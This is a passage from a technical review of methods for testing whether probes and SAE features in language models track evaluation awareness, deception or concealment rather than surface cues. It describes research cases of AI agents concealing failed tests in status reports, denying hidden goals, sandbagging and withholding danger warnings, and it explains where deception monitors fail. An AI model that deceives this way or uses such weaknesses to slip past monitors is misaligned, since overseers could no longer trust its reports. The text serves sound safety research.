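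Length could have produced a similar result. Benchmark prompts had a median of 248 characters, and the raw chat prompts had a median of 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bins and drew the same number of chat prompts from each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. This matched lengths only between the two cells of the usual set-up. The MuTual lines are shorter than the chat prompts, so the probe trained on four cells could still have used length to separate the two conversational cells.

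Some of the rewritten prompts contained an answer that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in. The first probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards. Real benchmark questions come without answers, which may be why including them made the rewrites look less like tests. An artefact of rewriting can therefore hide a confound as well as create one.

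One could also argue that the 94.5% are not errors. The labels are based on where each prompt came from, but people who want help from a chatbot rarely write out four options for it to choose from, so someone who saw only the rewritten prompt might reasonably guess that it was a test. The experiment shows that the probe follows format, but format may be part of what makes a prompt an evaluation. Rewriting strategic texts carries the same risk, since removing the usual wording can also remove part of the strategy.

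### What the retrained probe may have learned

The conversational evaluation is the weakest cell. It uses opening lines from MuTual without the rest of the dialogue or the question about it, so little apart from their source makes them evaluations. Devbunova describes them as an approximation. Because her test split contained the same sources as the training split, the second probe could have reached its high scores by learning to recognise MuTual rather than evaluations in general.

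If the four kinds of prompt form compact clusters in activation space, a linear probe with thousands of inputs can usually separate any two of them from the other two, even if the pairing is meaningless. A control similar to Hewitt and Liang's random labels would test for this by putting the original benchmark and chat prompts in one class and the other two kinds in a second. If a probe learned this meaningless distinction just as well, its success on the meaningful pairing would be weak evidence of evaluation awareness.

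The better test is to run the probe on a source it has never seen. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, safety benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. She concludes that such probes are not general-purpose safety monitors. We would also expect this result if the probes had learned to recognize their training sources. But these prompts imitate requests from real users, so they may contain no sign of a test to detect.

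*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Devbunova's prompts in a much larger study. The models themselves were asked to classify the prompts, and the best AUROC in 32 model runs was 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model Devbunova had studied, scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on the four cells, no better than chance.

They also trained probes on other data and tested them on the four cells, using ten Gemma models. The AUROC ranged from 0.631 to 0.752 at each model's best layer, but from 0.459 to 0.601 when averaged over all layers. The first range is too optimistic because the best layer was chosen from several dozen after seeing the results. The probes and models differ from Devbunova's, so the comparison is rough, but performance this far below hers suggests that her second probe benefited from being trained on the same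 sources it was tested on.

Nayan and colleagues are more confident in another conclusion, that rewriting prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) damaged Gemma 2 9B Instruct's answers but not its internal representation of evaluation. The model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8% after the rewrites, but a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98.

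However, the rewrites in that probe test were mild. They added a request for JSON output at the end of each prompt, or a statement at the start that the AI is undergoing testing, but left the original text in place, so any difference in format between the two classes remained. That difference is large. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that, on the same set of prompts, a classifier using only word counts separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.993, and one using only length reached 0.595. The probe's robustness to these rewrites is therefore to be expected whether it tracked evaluation or format.

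### SAE features in the four cells

Nayan and colleagues also recorded SAE features of Gemma 3 1B in each cell. They call this part exploratory, but it shows how a pooled comparison can mislead. Both features in the table look like candidates for evaluation awareness when averaged over all prompts of each type. Feature 15800 averages 6.2 on evaluation prompts and 1.3 on deployment prompts, and feature 547 averages 23.1 and 15.9.

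| Prompts | Feature 15800 | Feature 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Evaluation, chat format | 0.04 | 44.6 |
| Deployment, chat format | 1.0 | 13.8 |
| Deployment, chat format, academic tone | 1.1 | 46.6 |

Neither feature 15800 nor feature 547 fits the name "evaluation". Feature 15800 behaves like the hypothetical feature C. It is active on the original benchmark questions but barely active on DeepSeek-V3's imitations of them, so it may respond to something particular to those datasets. Feature 547 is much more active on prompts in chat format than on those in benchmark format. Changing the tone of the deployment prompts more than triples its activation, to slightly above its level on the conversational evaluation prompts, though the context is still deployment.

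The last row of the table also shows why a researcher who wants to generalise beyond a few phrasings needs several wordings in every cell. Noël tested six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, keeping the task text identical. For each pair of presentations, the difference between the two average activations gave a direction in activation space. Directions from the same pair but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.375. Collecting more tasks would have made each direction more precise, but it would not have brought directions from different pairs closer together.

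### Reasoning passages with and without their cues

Wang and colleagues applied a similar design to SAE features, using five kinds of reasoning: explaining a causal mechanism, planning, backtracking, working out the consequences of an assumption, and induction from examples. For each kind, they had DeepSeek V4 Pro write 500 passages of about 280 to 420 words, then used 400 to choose features and kept 100 for testing.

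For each SAE and each kind of reasoning, they chose the feature with the largest value of

share of target passages that activate it − the larger of (share of background texts, highest share for any other kind of reasoning)

Comparing different kinds of reasoning helps exclude features for the model's general style. The same model wrote all the passages, so such a feature would be active on all of them and score poorly. Wang and colleagues then set a cutoff for each feature so that it flagged at most 5% of 208 background documents from the Pile, a large text collection. They fixed the features and cutoffs before scoring the test passages or creating the rewrites.

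Each test passage had two rewrites. The cue-free version kept the kind of reasoning and the broad topic but used new entities and sentences, with none of the listed cue words, their variants or close equivalents. The cue-only version kept the topic, setting, entities and certain trigger words but replaced the events to remove the reasoning.

Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the cue-free backtracking passages, while the two token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal, each detected under 5%. With 100 passages, the margin of error on the 66% is about 9 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap. The cutoffs were fixed, so Wang and colleagues could not have produced the gap by lowering the threshold for one feature.

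The results are less dramatic when all five kinds of reasoning are combined. Wang and colleagues average the share of cue-free passages that a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages that it correctly leaves unflagged. A feature that was never active would score 50%. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%. Temporal's score implies that its features flagged at least 48% of the cue-only passages, and more if they detected any cue-free ones. Three versions of Joint-Chunk, which rebuilds a passage's average and also predicts its neighbour's, scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. They did better than the token-level SAEs, but only 9 to 14 points better than a feature that is never active.

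### Whose trigger words the rewrites contain

The cue-only passages had to include one word that strongly activated the chosen BatchTopK feature and another that strongly activated the chosen Temporal feature. The cue-free passages had to avoid the trigger words found for the original. Both kinds of rewrite were therefore designed around the weaknesses of the token-level SAEs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison a "baseline-anchored lexical stress test". They argue that it suits their purpose of finding reasoning that lacks the obvious words.

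It is still an easier test for Mean-Chunk. A feature computed from an average is unlikely to depend on one word, but it might depend on a narrative style, frequent past-tense verbs, or words about obstacles and delays. The cue-only passages did not have to preserve any of these. To make the test equally hard, researchers could extend the word-count model from the insertion test to cover style, then write passages that contain no backtracking but for which the model predicts a high Mean-Chunk activation. If the feature stayed inactive on them, that would be much stronger evidence that it tracks backtracking.

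The scoring rule might also have favoured Mean-Chunk. Each document's score was the feature's highest activation in it, so a token-level feature had hundreds of chances to produce a high value and a passage-level feature had only a few. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues removed this difference by averaging the token-level features within 128-token passages, taking the highest passage average, and setting new cutoffs with the same 5% limit.

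For backtracking, averaging lowered BatchTopK's detection of the original passages by 31 percentage points and raised its correct rejection of cue-only passages by 24 points. Temporal's results changed by no more than 5 points, and Mean-Chunk's and Cross-Chunk's did not change. Some of BatchTopK's false alarms therefore came from single tokens with high activations. But averaging also made the feature less sensitive to real backtracking, so the feature was still not a good detector. The check kept the features that Wang and colleagues had chosen by highest token activation. Choosing again by passage average might have found better features and would have been fairer to the token-level SAEs.

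### Deception probes on harmless falsehoods

Testing whether a deception detector responds only to false statements requires negative cases in which someone says something false without trying to mislead anyone. Gupta and colleagues wrote such cases for two probes of Llama 3.3 70B's activations from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). The Instructed-Pairs probe was trained on scientific facts combined with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The Roleplaying probe was trained on scenarios in which a character had a reason to tell the truth or to lie.

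In the new cases, Gupta and colleagues asked the model to be sarcastic, to play a game of giving only wrong answers, or to speak as a character with limited knowledge. They also gave it deceptive lines from the Roleplaying data to paraphrase, translate or recite as an actor. Every case counts as honest, so the share a probe flags is its false positive rate.

| Harmless text | Instructed-Pairs probe | Roleplaying probe |
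|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactual statements, recital | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% | Below 36% |

Recital is the most informative case because the response can match the deceptive original word for word while serving a different purpose. In one example, the model plays a student in a rehearsal and is told to say, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." A probe that flags nearly all such recitals is tracking the words or the scene they describe.

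The lower rates are harder to interpret. In the printed alien example, the model correctly says that Russia is the largest country on Earth, so a low rate for aliens may partly reflect true statements. The printed paraphrase begins and ends with comments to the user, and averaging the probe's scores over the whole response combines the scores for these comments with those for the deceptive line. The Instructed-Pairs probe was also trained on statements without their last five tokens, whereas Gupta and colleagues tested it on complete responses.

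These tests cover only the cells without deception. They show that the cue is often enough to trigger the probes, but not whether the probes would miss a lie told in unusual wording or score real lies higher than recited ones. False positive rates also depend on the threshold, while an AUROC comparing lies with recitals of the same lines would not. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these probes under these conditions.

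The weakness was already partly known. According to Gupta and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged that their probes can detect topics related to deception rather than deception itself. Natarajan and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their own general-purpose deception probe, which flagged many harmless requests for fiction.

### Reversing the usual correlation

The design can also be used to test only the two cells that ordinary data lacks. In those cells the cue points to the wrong answer, so a probe that follows it has an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than chance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach. In one of its datasets, the instruction is to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The two options are the correct number in round brackets and a wrong number in square brackets, so the false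 answer is the one that follows the instruction. On this dataset, the paper's replications of the Instructed-Pairs and Roleplaying probes had AUROCs of 0.170 and 0.393 for Llama 3.3 70B.

They also asked the same factual questions of an ordinary assistant and of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the original conversations, the system prompt alone reveals whether the answer is true. Placing both answers under the character's prompt removed this clue. The AUROC of the Instructed-Pairs probe then fell from 0.862 to 0.438, while that of the Roleplaying probe fell only from 0.941 to 0.819.

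Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer. The probe scored 0.976 when both answers shared the character's prompt, which suggests that breaking the correlation in training can also help with cues that researchers did not target. Other cues may still remain, however. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe that passed all three of their tests for specific cues scored only 0.171 when both answers shared the character's prompt.

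These results also depend on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it fits the character the model is playing. Gupta and colleagues count false statements in character as honest. So when the Roleplaying probe flags a medieval peasant's false belief, it is right by the first definition and wrong by the second. Researchers can use either result to judge a feature only after deciding which definition the feature is supposed to track.

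### Writing the rewrites

A researcher could apply the procedure to the coding agent's status reports, some of which conceal failed tests. The researcher would need both honest reports and reports that conceal failures, each with and without the phrases that usually accompany concealment.

The first step is to write down what must stay the same. For a concealing report, this includes the tool calls, the test results, what the agent had seen by that point, and what a trusting reader would conclude from the report. The phrases to remove or add can come from the word-count model used in the insertion test.

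People can write the new versions, but a language model will usually do it when there are thousands of texts. It should be neither the model under study nor the one that checks the results, and it should not be given the feature's name or activations. Wang and colleagues used a separate request for each version, which keeps one version from influencing the next. Using two rewriting models is better than using one, because each tends to favor certain phrasings.

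Rewriting models also make odd mistakes. The model used in *RATE* (2024), a study of the models that score chatbot answers, often answered questions it was supposed to rewrite. It also produced phrases such as "annoyingly the same size" when asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, because sentiment is not well defined for such a text. Similarly, a status report that consists of a single file path has no evasive version, so the researcher should leave it out.

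### Checking that the strategy is unchanged

The checker should be a person or another model that doesn't know which cell a text belongs to. A checker asked a general question such as "Is this deceptive?" may rely on the phrases that the rewrite was supposed to vary. Concrete questions work better, such as whether someone who trusted the report would believe that the tests had passed, or whether the report mentions the failure anywhere. The researcher can compare the answers with the execution records, which stay the same when the prose is rewritten.

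Simple programs can catch some errors first. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes a check for edits that are supposed to change one detail. The check accepts an edit only if the edit replaces a single value and keeps the length within a fixed ratio. It rejects additions, such as changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends". The same check suits small edits to a report, such as replacing "passed" with "failed", but not complete rewrites.

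People should still read a sample. One member of von Klinski's team read every question in their final dataset. If a reader finds no errors in 60 randomly chosen texts, the true error rate is probably below 5%. If one version of an episode fails, the researcher should discard all four so that every cell contains the same episodes. The number of failures in each cell is also worth publishing. If checkers reject far more concealing reports in new wording than in the usual wording, concealment may be hard to express without its usual phrases, and the reports that pass may be unusual.

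*VoirDire* (2026), a study of language models as judges, divides the difference between a text's score and its rewrite's score into four parts: the intended change, accidental changes to the property that should have stayed fixed, other side effects of rewriting, and noise. The checks won't remove every error, and they don't have to, but the second and third parts should be small compared with the first.

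### Finding cues that the rewriting model added

Side effects of rewriting are easy to miss because a good rewrite can still carry the rewriting model's style. In Devbunova's data, for instance, every deployment prompt in benchmark format came from DeepSeek-V3, and every evaluation prompt in that format came from an existing benchmark. A probe could separate those two cells using DeepSeek-V3's phrasing. The simplest remedy is to pass the texts in all four cells through the same rewriting model. *RATE* uses a version of this idea, comparing texts rewritten once with texts rewritten twice, so that both carry the model's style.

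To measure the effect of rewriting itself, the researcher can use a neutral rewrite, asking the model to rephrase a concealing report but keep both the concealment and the usual phrases. Suppose the feature averages 4.0 on the original reports, 3.2 on the neutral rewrites and 2.9 on the rewrites without the usual phrases. Rewriting alone lowered the activation by 0.8, and removing the phrases lowered it by only another 0.3. Without the neutral rewrites, the comparison would suggest that the phrases account for the full drop of 1.1.

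After the reports are rewritten, a text-only classifier can test whether style still distinguishes concealing reports from honest ones. A classifier given every word will separate them by a legitimate difference in content, because an honest report has to mention the failure. The researcher should therefore limit its inputs to style, such as length, punctuation, sentence structure and common function words, and test it on episodes held out from training. An AUROC well above 0.5 means that the rewriting left or introduced a difference in style that the sequence-level feature could be using. The classifier's largest weights help identify that difference.

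The rewriting model can also reveal the label outright, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it filled in answers. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of deception probes, describes a filter for such leaks. The study gave a model a hint that changed the model's answer from the one it consistently gave without the hint, then kept only responses that did not mention the "answer key". For status reports, the equivalent leak would be a note such as "rewritten to hide the failure", which a text search can find.

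With two rewriting models, the researcher can set the feature's cutoff on one model's texts and measure its errors on the other's. If the strategy has a large effect on the feature in the first model's rewrites but almost none in the second's, the feature was probably responding to something the first model added. The researcher should first check that the second model's concealing reports still conceal the failure.

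## Comparing agent trajectories with the same messages but different knowledge or goals

Rewriting can separate concealment from its usual phrases, but honest and concealing reports still differ in content because an honest report has to mention the failure. A stricter comparison keeps the agent's message identical and changes what the agent knows or wants. So far, the evidence from such comparisons is about probes, not sequence-level SAE features.

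### What has to differ

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that in models with left-to-right attention, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. If the weights are the same, two identical histories give identical feature values, apart from rounding errors.

An agent can act differently after identical histories because software usually samples each token from the model's probabilities. The agent might admit a failure in seven runs out of ten and hide it in the other three. No feature can separate those runs before their first differing token. To compare two copies of the same message, a researcher therefore has to change the earlier context, the weights, or something the model writes before the message.

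| What changes | What the comparison isolates | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier context | The effect of information or incentives on one model | The words that convey the information or incentive |
| Weights | The effect of a belief or goal from training | Everything else that training changed |
| Sampled continuation | The effect of what the model did after one prompt | The wording of what it did |

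*Telling FIBS* includes a test of each kind. Its probes detect statements that a model believes to be false, and one probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens.

For the context test, the researchers trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to steer questions about computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny having this goal, but only for users whom the system prompt marked as enterprise customers. For enterprise users, the probe separated false denials of the Bird Labs goal from true denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. For free users, with whom the model behaved normally, the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe flagged only 2% of the Bird Labs denials. The word "enterprise" can't explain the first result, because it precedes both kinds of denial. The topic of the question may have helped, but it was the same for free users, so it probably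 accounts for no more than the 0.75.

In the weights test, two fine-tuned models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. The probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But fine-tuning changes many things, so a probe could score well by detecting which model wrote the denial. A crossed design would rule this out. Model A would have goal A, model B would have goal B, and each would deny both goals. A feature that tracks only the model or only the topic could not separate the two lies from the two true denials.

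Researchers also need to know whether a fine-tuned model believes what it denies. In *Did you lie?*, three detectors had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies induced by a prompt, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on lies from fine-tuned models. To find the cause, the researchers put one of the trained secrets, the user's gender, into a system prompt instead. One detector, a probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on this version, so fine-tuning probably caused its lower accuracy on the fine-tuned models. The other two were near chance even with the prompt, which suggests that they could not detect this kind of lie at all.

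The third test in *Telling FIBS* used its prompts with hints that can change a model's usual answer. The researchers sampled up to 16 responses to each prompt to get some that followed the model's original belief and some that did not. Because these responses gave different answers, the researchers appended the same follow-up question and short reply to both kinds and applied the probe to those tokens. The probe's AUROC was near 1 for all but the smaller models. But if the hint always pointed away from the model's belief, a reader could also do well by checking whether the answer followed the hint.

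### Four conditions with one message

In a game like *Four Bridges*, another player might propose a plan that sends someone into the deadly room. In every condition, the agent replies, "Sounds good, let's do that." A private note either names the deadly room or says that the agent has not been told which room it is. The rules either reward the agent when a rival is lost or give all players a shared score. The table shows invented mean activations on the reply.

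| Feature | Neither | Gains only | Knows only | Knows and gains | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger as a topic | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the deadly room | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Incentive to stay silent | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Knowledge plus incentive | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Strategic withholding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Replies that fit the situation | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

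The interaction is calculated as in a two-by-two test of single texts, so for strategic withholding it is 5 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 4. Comparing only the first and last conditions would give the same difference of 4 for knowledge, incentive, their sum and withholding, whereas the interaction separates withholding from the other three.

The last row shows why researchers also need the four separate means. An agent that knows about the danger and shares the group's score would normally warn the others, so "Sounds good" is an unlikely reply in that condition. A feature that responds to replies that fit the situation would be less active there. Its interaction would also be 4, but its four means would be very different from those of a feature that tracks withholding.

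Because the reply is so unlikely in that condition, the researcher will usually have to insert it into the transcript. The model's activations are the same as they would be if it had sampled those tokens, but features for surprising text may respond. The researcher can measure the probability the model assigns to the reply in each condition, and check whether the feature being tested responds similarly to unlikely replies that have nothing to do with danger.

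An SAE's encoder can also produce an interaction that the model's activations do not contain. Suppose knowledge and incentive each add 2 to a feature's value before the encoder applies its cut-off. The values are 0 with neither, 2 with either one alone and 4 with both, so there is no interaction. If the encoder sets everything below 3 to zero, the values become 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the interaction is 4. A monitor might still work well with such a feature, but the result would not show that the model represents withholding as more than the sum of its two conditions. Comparing the values before the cut-off would show whether the encoder produced the interaction.

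With n independent replies in each condition and a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the interaction is

2s / √n

If s is 2 and n is 100, the standard error is 0.4, so an interaction of 4 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. When the same scenarios appear in all four conditions, calculating one interaction per scenario and averaging them is better because it removes differences between scenarios.

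The test also works only if the agent has the strategy. To check this, the researcher can let the agent write its own replies in the same four contexts. If it warns the others in 85% of runs when the score is shared and in 10% when it gains from a rival's loss, its silence depends on its incentive. If it warns them equally often under both incentives, it has no such strategy for the feature to track, and an interaction in the feature's activation must have another cause.

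### Which tokens to pool

The feature should be measured only on the tokens of the matched reply, because the rest of the transcript contains the words that differ between conditions. Suppose a feature for dangerous rooms has the value 10 on each token of a 20-token note and zero elsewhere. When the note is present, the feature's average over a 500-token transcript is 0.4 and its maximum is 10. Either result could be mistaken for activation on the agent's reply, where the feature is zero.

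A LessWrong post on averaging and deception probes shows how much the choice of tokens can matter. It tested probes on 912 answers from a dataset on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), before and after replacing each answer with a fixed sentence that stated the same choice. The replacement raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428 when activations were averaged over the whole response, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 when only the last four tokens were used. The two methods used separately trained probes, so training may explain some of the difference.

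Attention carries information from the note and the rules into the reply's activations, so pooling over the reply does not remove the influence of the earlier context. A feature can track the strategy only because of this influence, but the note's wording can also affect the result. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, for almost all possible weights, different prompts give different activations at the last token, and reports no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models. Changing even an irrelevant word in the note will therefore almost certainly change the activations on "Sounds good". The researcher should measure how much such changes move the feature and compare this with the effect of knowledge or incentive.

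A better design makes each room number equally common in dangerous and harmless contexts. The private note can name room 2 or room 3 as deadly, and the plan can send the other player to room 2 or room 3. The plan is dangerous when the numbers match and harmless when they differ, so across the four combinations each number appears twice in the dangerous contexts and twice in the harmless ones. Danger can still be detected from a number repeated within one context, so some versions of the plan should replace the number with a description, such as "the one with the blue door".

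### When one model reads another's transcript

Researchers often can't obtain activations from the model that wrote a transcript, so they run the text through an open model instead. *AgentDecept* ran trajectories from Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on GLM's activations. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* used Gemma features to describe games of Diplomacy played by Qwen3-235B. It calls such features "tags" for properties of the text, which accurately describes what they can establish.

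In the four-condition test, a reader model given only the public chat gets the same text every time, so the interaction in its features is exactly zero. If it also gets the private notes and the rules, it may represent the agent as withholding something, as a person reading the transcript would. But if two agents with the same notes send the same reply, one to gain an advantage and the other because it has confused the rooms, the reader's features will be identical for both.

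A replay result can therefore support the claim that a transcript contains evidence of deception and that this evidence is easy to extract from the reader's activations. That may be enough for a monitor, but the result can't show that the feature tracks the author's plan. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that detectors relying entirely on the monitor's own knowledge may catch a strategic deceiver only when it makes a mistake.

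The reader may also lack evidence that was available to the author. The Diplomacy study divided games of about 50,000 tokens into spans of 1,024, so Gemma processed only about 2% of a game at a time. If an agent made a promise in one span and broke it 5,000 tokens later, no single set of activations could reflect both events.

Replaying a transcript through the model that wrote it avoids these problems if every token is the same, including any reasoning. This is easy to get wrong because the standard formatting for some models deletes reasoning from earlier turns. *Telling FIBS* reports that the default formatting deletes this reasoning for Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 but keeps it for Kimi K3.

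Probes trained on text that a model has only read can also work on text that it writes. *Telling FIBS* used roughly 163,000 training transcripts. Most of the models it studied had written none of them, and no model had written more than 3%. The best probes still reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on agents' own actions in two test environments, where some agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. The probes could have detected the instruction, but that alone would not have produced such high scores, because the negative cases included steps from the same episodes before the agent acted on it.

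If a model had written most of the deceptive examples and only read the honest ones, a probe could also have learned to recognise the model's own writing instead of deception. The researchers therefore added examples by other writers to the groups that contained text from the models.

In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) also report successful transfer. They compressed a model's activations into 128 numbers and trained probes on them. Probes trained only on synthetic reasoning worked on the model's own generations. In both studies, however, the same model processed the training and test texts. The results support training a probe on text by other writers, but they provide little evidence on whether GLM's activations reveal what a Gemini agent was planning.

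### Deception with and without an instruction

Much of the training data for deception probes comes from models instructed to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested whether probes transfer between this setting and one in which the model deceives without being told to.

Luikham gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct a scenario, a fact and a question about the fact. In the instructed setting, the prompt told the model to answer honestly, fabricate something or omit relevant information. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt only described an incentive. In one scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety log after a guard failure has injured a worker, and reporting the failure will bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. The user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury.

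The labels came from the instruction in the first setting and from a judge model in the second. Luikham checked the judge against 120 hand-labelled responses and found 85% agreement on whether a response fabricated something and 82% on whether it omitted something. The probes used activations from either the response or the last token of the prompt. The table shows results at layer 35, the best layer overall.

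| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, response | Instructed, response | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous, response | Instructed, response | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous, response | Spontaneous, response | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous, response | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous, last prompt token | 0.530 | 0.604 |

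Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse, but the two test sets were not equally difficult. Relative to a probe trained in the same setting as the test, the probe trained on spontaneous deception kept 98% of the balanced accuracy, and the probe trained on instructed deception kept about 96%. This gap is small, given that the instructed probe's accuracy varied by about two percentage points either way between training runs. The instructed probe's accuracy also depended on the layer, and was 0.50 at layers 20 and 25.

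The asymmetry was much clearer when the probes had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. A probe trained on spontaneous responses identified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. A probe trained on instructed responses identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, although it identified more than 99% of honest responses. Random guessing among the three classes would be right a third of the time.

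Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that learns to detect them also works on more obvious cases. Another suggestion is that the judge's noisier labels made the probe less likely to rely on details of one setting. The experiment doesn't test either explanation. A third possibility is that the instructed probes partly learned to recognise the instructions, which name the type of deception and are absent from the spontaneous prompts.

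The directions that separated honest from deceptive responses were partly shared between the settings. Their cosine similarity was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for random directions. At the last prompt token, the similarities were only 0.052 and 0.008. In steering, directions from instructed deception generally had the stronger effect, the opposite of the asymmetry seen with the probes.

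The weak result for spontaneous deception at the last prompt token suggests that a linear probe could not detect a decision to deceive before the model began its answer. For a given prompt, the activations at that token are the same whether the sampled answer is honest or deceptive, so they can at most indicate how likely deception is.

The strong results all use response tokens, and the responses were not matched. The prompt states the true fact, so a deceptive answer often contradicts it or leaves it out. A probe could detect that mismatch in both settings without representing why the model created it. The transfer is good evidence that instructed and spontaneous deception share something in this one model, but it does not establish that what they share is a strategy.

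### Pressured tasks and their twins

*AgentDecept* makes the comparison in a setting closer to ordinary agent work. It has 477 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday services such as Gmail and Spotify, and each task puts the agent under some pressure to mislead the user. The pressure can be, for example, an order from someone in authority, a threat to the agent's future use, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. Each task has a matching version that keeps the user's request and any unrelated changes to the task but removes the message, altered data or restriction that creates the pressure.

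In one task, the user wants the agent to add friends' suggestions to a playlist for a trip to Bangkok. At turn 17, the project's owner writes that nobody may change the playlist until after a meeting. The twin run doesn't include this message. Suppose the agent rereads the comments in the run with the message and edits the playlist in the twin. The next tool results will differ, and every later activation will depend on them. In their final reports, the two agents may describe different events, so a difference in a feature could reflect the pressure from the owner's message, the events or the wording.

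Sampling can make the runs diverge even earlier, and two runs of the same pressure-free task can also diverge. *AgentDecept* therefore uses the pressure-free run only as a reference, and its auditor judges each report against the record of the run that produced it.

A scheduled pressure may also never reach the agent. When the researchers delayed a notice to turn 15 in 24 tasks, only 9 of the Gemini 3.8 Flash runs received it, because many had already finished. Four of the six runs that the auditor judged deceptive never received the notice. A researcher who compared features by assigned condition would have counted those four as responses to pressure.

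To keep the histories matched for longer, the researcher can save a run just before the pressure arrives and continue it in separate branches. The branches are identical up to that point, so any difference in a feature must come from what follows. The researcher can also use branching to run the four-condition test in a realistic task. The four branches combine a tool result showing that an email was sent or that it failed with a notice that failures will or will not count against the agent. The researcher then inserts the same report, "The email has been sent", into all four branches before the agent does anything else.

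A feature for false reports should be active in both branches where the email failed. A feature for strategic misreporting should be more active when the failure would also count against the agent. To study what happens later, the researcher can continue each branch several times and compare the differences between branches with the variation within each one.

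## Scoring held-out episodes whose strategy is known

A matched comparison shows how a feature responds to contexts that researchers built. A monitor has to work on episodes that arise in ordinary use, so the feature should also be tested on new episodes that weren't used to select it. Most published tests of this kind in agents evaluate probes. A few also score named SAE features, but these are per-token features, not sequence-level ones.

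### What to fix and what to hold out

The researcher has to settle on the feature, the direction in which it should change, the pooling rule, the tokens to pool, the threshold and any prompts before scoring the test episodes, because adjusting them on those episodes can inflate the result. *Telling FIBS*, whose probes score a reply to a follow-up question, used a more specific question in one of its two test environments because vaguer ones gave false positives in the long episodes there. In the other environment, the choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen3.5 model and by at most 0.06 on those with 9 billion parameters or more.

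The safest design uses separate groups of episodes for choosing the feature, setting the threshold and running a final test that the researcher scores only once. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) came close to this. In its experiment, an operator forbids one agent to reveal a secret, such as an access token for deploying software, and a second agent asks for it repeatedly over as many as 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times before giving in. A text search for the secret finds every leak, so the researcher can label the episodes without a judge. For one of the two models, Raghav published the analysis plan, alarm threshold and success criterion before collecting the test episodes.

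How much a held-out score proves depends on what the test episodes still have in common with the others.

| Researchers hold out | A good score rules out | Training and test still share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole episodes | Recognising particular episodes | Files, names and tasks of the scenario |
| Whole scenarios | Recognising a scenario's subject | Rules, tools and names of roles |
| Whole games or sets of tools | Recognising the game's vocabulary | The model, and perhaps the labelling method |

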